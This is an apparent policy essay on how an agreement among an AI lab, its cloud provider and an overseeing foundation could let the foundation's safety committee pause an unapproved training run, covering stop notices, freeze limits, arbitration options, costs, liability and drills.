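Suppose a lab, its cloud provider and a foundation have signed an agreement. Three hours into an unapproved training run, the safety committee's chair, acting for the foundation, orders the provider to pause it. Ten minutes later, the lab's chief executive orders the provider to continue. The provider's night staff can't work out who is right, and the agreement shouldn't require them to. It should require them to pause the run while others settle the dispute, because the lab can resume the run later, but without a pause it might finish before the dispute is settled.

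### The stop instruction

A stop instruction should fit on one page and contain:

- the account and the job's identifier or, if the chair doesn't know the identifier, the machines and the starting time
- the condition in the agreement that the run breaks, and a statement that the committee has recorded no approval
- the act the chair wants: refuse, pause or preserve
- the date, the time and a serial number, so that nobody can reuse an old instruction
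- a digital signature and the name of a person to call

The chair will often not know the training job's identifier unless the lab gives the committee a live list of its jobs, so the agreement should require the lab to provide that list.

The provider checks the signature against the keys that the foundation registered when it signed the agreement. It then telephones the foundation to catch any use of a stolen key, using a number registered at the same time, never one in the message. If nobody answers, the provider should still pause the job, since the signature is valid and the pause is easy to reverse. It doesn't need to check whether the chief executive's message is genuine, because even a genuine one can't lift the pause. Only a valid approval from the committee, a withdrawal by the foundation, a ruling or the passing of a time limit can lift it.

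Before stopping the job, the provider blocks anyone from deleting the job's data and saved models or copying them out of the account. It then stops the job and refuses any request to start the same run on other machines. On bare metal, where the provider doesn't operate the lab's software, it may have to cut the network or the power, which destroys any work since the last saved copy. If the lab saves a copy every hour, the loss is at most 2,048 chip-hours, or about $10,800 at SpaceX's June prices. The lab's other jobs continue, and the lab can use the 2,048 chips for approved work in the meantime.

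The provider should wait until the evidence is safe, then send the same short notice to the foundation, the committee, the lab's general counsel, every director and the account's usual address.

### How long the freeze lasts

A freeze with no time limit would let one mistaken or malicious notice block a job indefinitely. The rules of the Singapore International Arbitration Centre (SIAC, 2025) offer one model for a time limit. They allow an arbitrator to order one side not to frustrate a case without first notifying that side. The applicant then has 12 hours to deliver all the papers to the other side and certify that it has done so, or explain what it tried. If it does neither, the order expires after three days. Otherwise the order expires after 14 days, unless the arbitrator replaces it after hearing everyone.

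A lab's agreement could borrow these numbers. With the chair's signature alone, the provider would freeze the job for three days. If the foundation sent the lab's board its reasons and a second authorised signature within 12 hours, the freeze would last up to 14 days, and only whoever was deciding the dispute could extend it. The freeze's expiry should never count as approval, so if a run of that size needs the committee's signature, the provider should still refuse to restart it without one.

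### Who decides

A US federal court can issue a temporary restraining order to hold matters in place until a judge can hear both sides. According to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*, a judge may issue one without notice to the other side only if sworn facts show immediate and irreparable injury. The applicant's lawyer must also certify any efforts to give notice and why the judge shouldn't require it. Such an order lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. According to University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)*, the other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice.

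A dispute between the social network Parler and AWS shows how long a court can take to rule on a cloud provider's suspension of a customer. On January 9, 2021, AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account at the end of the next day because Parler was failing to control posts that encouraged violence. Parler asked for a restraining order on the morning of January 11, after AWS had cut it off. Its lawyers had not certified any effort to notify AWS, so the judge ordered them to notify it and set a timetable. She heard both sides by video on January 14 and refused the request on January 21 (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2021).

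Parler spent those ten days without AWS's service, and it lost mainly because of its contract. AWS could suspend a customer in breach "immediately upon notice", and Parler didn't deny that the posts broke AWS's rules. It also admitted that damages could make up for much of its harm. A lab that challenged a pause under a clear clause would face the same difficulties, and its job would stay paused until the judge decided. Without such a clause, the overseer would have to sue, and the job would keep running in the meantime. The agreement's terms for what happens during a dispute therefore matter more than the court's speed.

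Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker the parties have agreed to obey. Because a full tribunal can take weeks or months to set up, many institutions will first appoint an emergency arbitrator. The International Chamber of Commerce's *2026 Arbitration Rules* provide for an appointment normally within two days and an order within 15 days after the arbitrator receives the file. The fee is $50,000. The rules apply to those who signed the arbitration agreement, their successors, and anyone else it may bind. A foundation that has signed the three-party agreement can therefore use them easily if that agreement has an arbitration clause, but a foundation that is only a beneficiary would have to argue that the clause covers it.

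Since June 2026, an ICC emergency arbitrator can also make a preliminary order without telling the other side. ICC (2026) gives the destruction of evidence as one reason to do so. But Taylor and Lu warn in *ICC 2026 Rules* that national courts may not enforce such orders. Arbitrators can penalise disobedience later, for example by ordering the party to pay costs, but that would matter little to an executive who already had the model.

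Stockholm's arbitration institute, the SCC, is faster. It monitors a dedicated email address on evenings and weekends, tries to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and gives that person five days to decide (Lowther and Hummelmose, 2026, *SCC Practice Note*). Decisions in 2023–2025 took an average of 5.3 days from referral (SCC Arbitration Institute, *New SCC Practice Note on emergency arbitrator decisions 2023-2025*). The institute charges €20,000 (SCC Arbitration Institute, *Emergency arbitrator*).

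But of 11 SCC applications in those years, only two succeeded in full and three in part. Irreparable harm was the hardest requirement to meet, and arbitrators found none in six cases. One success was a Danish company's claim against a former Russian subsidiary that had kept using its trademarks after the Russian state took over the subsidiary's management. The subsidiary barely took part, and the arbitrator ruled against it four days after the referral, partly because damages might not repair a trademark's lost reputation. A foundation could make a similar argument about a model with a secret loyalty. Its argument would be weaker if it could show only a missing signature, and it would then depend more on the model clause's statement about harm.

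SIAC's orders without notice are faster still, since the arbitrator must decide within 24 hours of being appointed, but they are hard to get. SIAC accepted one of four applications in the procedure's first year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In the other three, it appointed an arbitrator only after all parties had received the papers.

An agreement can name a standing expert in advance to save time finding a decision-maker. The Court of Arbitration for Sport does something like this at the Olympics by keeping a group of arbitrators on call. The Russian skier Aleksandr Bolshunov applied to it on January 28, 2026 over his exclusion from the Winter Games, and an arbitrator ruled the next day without an in-person hearing, according to Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. The case raised a threshold question about when the dispute had begun, and that kind of question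 is quicker to settle than most.

A standing expert at a lab could act as quickly if the agreement limited the expert to deciding whether the run needed an approval and whether it had one. A retired judge or an experienced engineer could determine that from the approval log in an hour or two. The expert shouldn't decide whether the run is dangerous or the policy is sensible, which would take far longer. The agreement should name two or three experts so that one is always awake, and require that they be paid in advance. Their decision would bind everyone until a court or arbitrator replaced it. But an expert can't punish a provider that ignores the decision, so the foundation would still need a court for that.

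### Why the provider can't hand the dispute to a court

A provider that receives conflicting orders might consider interpleader, a procedure for a firm that holds something two people claim. If two rival boards each demand the $1 million in a company's bank account, for example, the bank can pay the money into court and ask the judge to decide who gets it. The judge then normally releases the bank from the case, and the boards litigate against each other. The federal interpleader statute requires only $500 at stake and claimants from different states, and it lets the judge bar the claimants from suing the bank elsewhere.

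This works because the money is worth roughly the same after a year in the court's account, and neither board gains anything while it sits there. A provider can't hold a training job in the same way without favoring one side. If it keeps the machines on, the chief executive wins by the next day, and if it turns them off, the overseer has what it asked for. The provider would have to choose between them before the judge had read the papers.

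The two claims also differ in kind. The boards want the same money, whereas the foundation wants the provider to keep a promise and makes no claim to the lab's machines or model. Interpleader protects a firm from paying one debt twice, but it isn't designed to free a firm from incompatible promises. A provider that has promised the lab uninterrupted service and the foundation a pause would still owe both, so the agreement has to specify which promise prevails.

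After the pause, interpleader could help if the chief executive demanded the saved models and the foundation wanted them preserved. The provider could ask a judge to name a neutral custodian for the models and for any fees that the lab refused to release.

### The unapproved run on the clock

Suppose the provider has the same two business days to respond as a bank. If the 24-hour run starts at 9 a.m. on a Monday and the chair writes at noon, the provider has until noon on Wednesday, 27 hours after the run has finished. An executive who wanted to avoid the overseer would start the run on a Friday evening, because the provider would then have until Tuesday to respond.

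Going to court would be little more help. If the foundation's lawyers file ten hours into the run and the judge holds a hearing three days after the filing, as in Parler's case, the run will have ended more than two days before the hearing.

| Arrangement | When the run stops | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| The provider needs a signed approval before it releases the chips | It never starts | 0 |
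| Automatic hold within 15 minutes of the chair's notice | After 3 hours 15 minutes | 6,656 |
| A standing expert has to agree first and takes 12 hours | After 15 hours | 30,720 |
| A judge signs an order without a hearing, 20 hours into the run | After 20 hours | 40,960 |
| The provider has two business days to respond | It finishes | 49,152 |
| A judge waits for a hearing | It finishes | 49,152 |

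Even the automatic hold lets the run use about 14% of its planned computing. The partly trained model might already have some of the behaviour the executive wanted, and someone could finish training it elsewhere. Blocking copies of the model from leaving the account is therefore as important as stopping the chips.

### What a mistaken stop costs

Pausing first means the lab sometimes loses time for nothing. Halting everything for a day would cost about $41 million at the $1.25 billion a month that Bloomberg reported for Anthropic's SpaceX contract, or about $102 million at the $3.1 billion a month in the October prospectus. Halting only 2,048 of the 325,000 chips for a day costs about $260,000 at the June price of $1.25 billion a month. AESOP Academy (2026) put the first SpaceX site at an estimated 220,000 chips. Dividing the whole monthly bill among those chips alone raises the figure to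 about $380,000, which is too high because the contract also covers a second site.

The cost then depends on how long the decision takes. The table assumes that the provider pauses at once, the chips stand idle until the decision, and the decision goes against the overseer.

| Who decides | Days of freeze | 2,048 chips | All 325,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing expert, by the next day | 1 | $260,000 | $41 million |
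| An emergency arbitrator at the SCC's average pace | About 6 | $1.6 million | $260 million |
| A court at the pace of Parler's case | 10 | $2.6 million | $410 million |
| An emergency arbitrator at the ICC's time limits | 17 | $4.4 million | $700 million |

A lab could tolerate a wrong answer in the third column but not in the fourth. If the lab can use the chips for other approved work during the freeze, the delay to the run is almost all that remains in the third column. That delay could still be expensive if the run was meant to fix a product fault, and no published price measures it.

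### Who pays for it

The provider should have a duty to act only on what the notice says, as a bank acts only on the documents presented under a letter of credit. If the notice is complete and the signature valid, the provider is not liable to the lab for obeying it. It remains liable if it ignores a valid notice, skips the signature check or stops the wrong job.

The lab should then bear the ordinary cost of an honest mistake, since the overseer is trying to enforce the lab's own policy. It does so by continuing to pay for the machines and by indemnifying the provider and the foundation against claims over the stop. Part of the money for the indemnity should sit in a blocked account, like the overseer's legal budget.

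A cap limits what the foundation could owe if it was careless. One reasonable cap is the cost of the named job's chips for the longest freeze, about $3.6 million for 2,048 chips and 14 days. The same calculation for SpaceX's whole contract gives about $575 million, a risk no foundation could sensibly accept. Courts calculate security for an injunction in a similar way, and an ICC emergency arbitrator may require security too. So a foundation can probably afford to go to court to stop one job, but probably not to stop everything.

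An overseer should be liable without the indemnity's protection if it:

- sends a notice that it knows to be false, for instance after seeing a valid approval
- refuses to withdraw once the lab has produced the approval
- uses a stop to extract money, help a competitor or win a quarrel over jobs
- recklessly names an entire account when it means one job

New York courts generally won't enforce a liability cap in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing, whatever the agreement says.

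An overseer with no contractual right takes a bigger risk, because the lab might sue it for interference if it persuades a provider to break its contract with the lab. In Parler's case, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington noted that under Washington law, exercising one's own legal interests in good faith isn't improper interference. A foundation using a signed right to stop jobs could rely on the same principle where it applies, but an outsider who only sent the provider letters would have a weaker defense.

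### How the right can lapse

An overseer can lose its right without anyone openly attacking it.

| What happens | Contractual answer | Limit of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The lab and the provider amend the contract | No change without the overseer's signature | The overseer may sign under pressure |
| The contract expires or one side ends it | The right lasts as long as the provider supplies training machines, and the overseer gets early warning | Nobody can make the provider sign the next contract |
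| The lab stops paying the overseer | Money paid in advance into a blocked account | The money runs out |
| Somebody replaces the people who run the overseer | Only an independent body can remove them | Whoever controls that body controls the right |
| The lab trains with another provider | The lab promises to train only with providers that have signed | The new provider has promised nothing |
| The lab trains in its own data centres | The same promise, plus a key held by the committee | No outside firm can switch the machines off |
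| Keys expire and telephone numbers change | Regular tests | Somebody has to run them |

Three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days, and no clause in a cloud contract would have kept them on the board. A separate foundation's right to instruct the cloud provider survives a change of the lab's board, but only if the new board can't also choose the foundation's directors.

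The other problem is the lab's move to its own data centres, which Anthropic is already planning on a large scale. If the lab breaks its promise to train only with providers that have signed, the foundation has a legal claim against the lab but no provider it can tell to stop the training. A judge could order the lab to stop, but that would be slower. The committee's key would still protect the encrypted copy of a model, but the leadership could train a new one from scratch. The nearest substitute for a signed provider is an agreement with the firm that operates the lab's machines, if there is one and it can stop a single job.

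### A checklist and a drill

Someone judging a claimed right should ask to see documents that answer these questions:

1. Has the provider signed a promise to the overseer itself?
2. Does that promise prevail over the newest order form and over any ban on suspending service?
3. Can the overseer send an instruction at any hour without the leadership's consent?
4. Must the provider pause the job within minutes, before anyone decides who is right?
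5. Does the freeze stop the lab's own administrators from deleting or copying the data?
6. Are the people who send instructions, and the expert who rules on them, safe from dismissal or non-payment by the leadership?
7. Who pays for a mistaken stop, and where is the money now?
8. Which of the lab's training machines does the agreement leave out?
9. When does the agreement end, and who has to warn the overseer?
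10. When did somebody last test it?

If the answer to any of the first four is no, the overseer can ask for a stop but can't count on getting one.

Good procedures can still fail in practice, so the foundation should run a drill at least twice a year. The lab starts a harmless, unapproved job on a few chips without telling the provider or the leadership when. The chair sends a real stop instruction. Ten minutes later, somebody using the chief executive's credentials orders the provider to continue, while an administrator tries to delete the job's data and restart the job on other machines. The foundation also sends a second instruction, signed with an expired key, against a different job. Finally, the committee issues a valid approval.

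The provider passes if it pauses the first job within 15 minutes, keeps it paused, blocks the deletion and the restart, rejects the second instruction, and resumes the job soon after the approval arrives. It fails if anyone there calls the chief executive to ask whether the stop is all right. The foundation should time each step and give the results to the lab's full board.

A provider loses nothing by obeying a test order on eight chips, so passing that test is weak evidence of how it would treat a job its customer cared about. Once a year, the foundation should pause a real, approved run for an hour. The lab would have to agree to the test, but not to its date. On 2,048 chips, the pause would cost about $10,800, and the lab would also lose any unsaved work.
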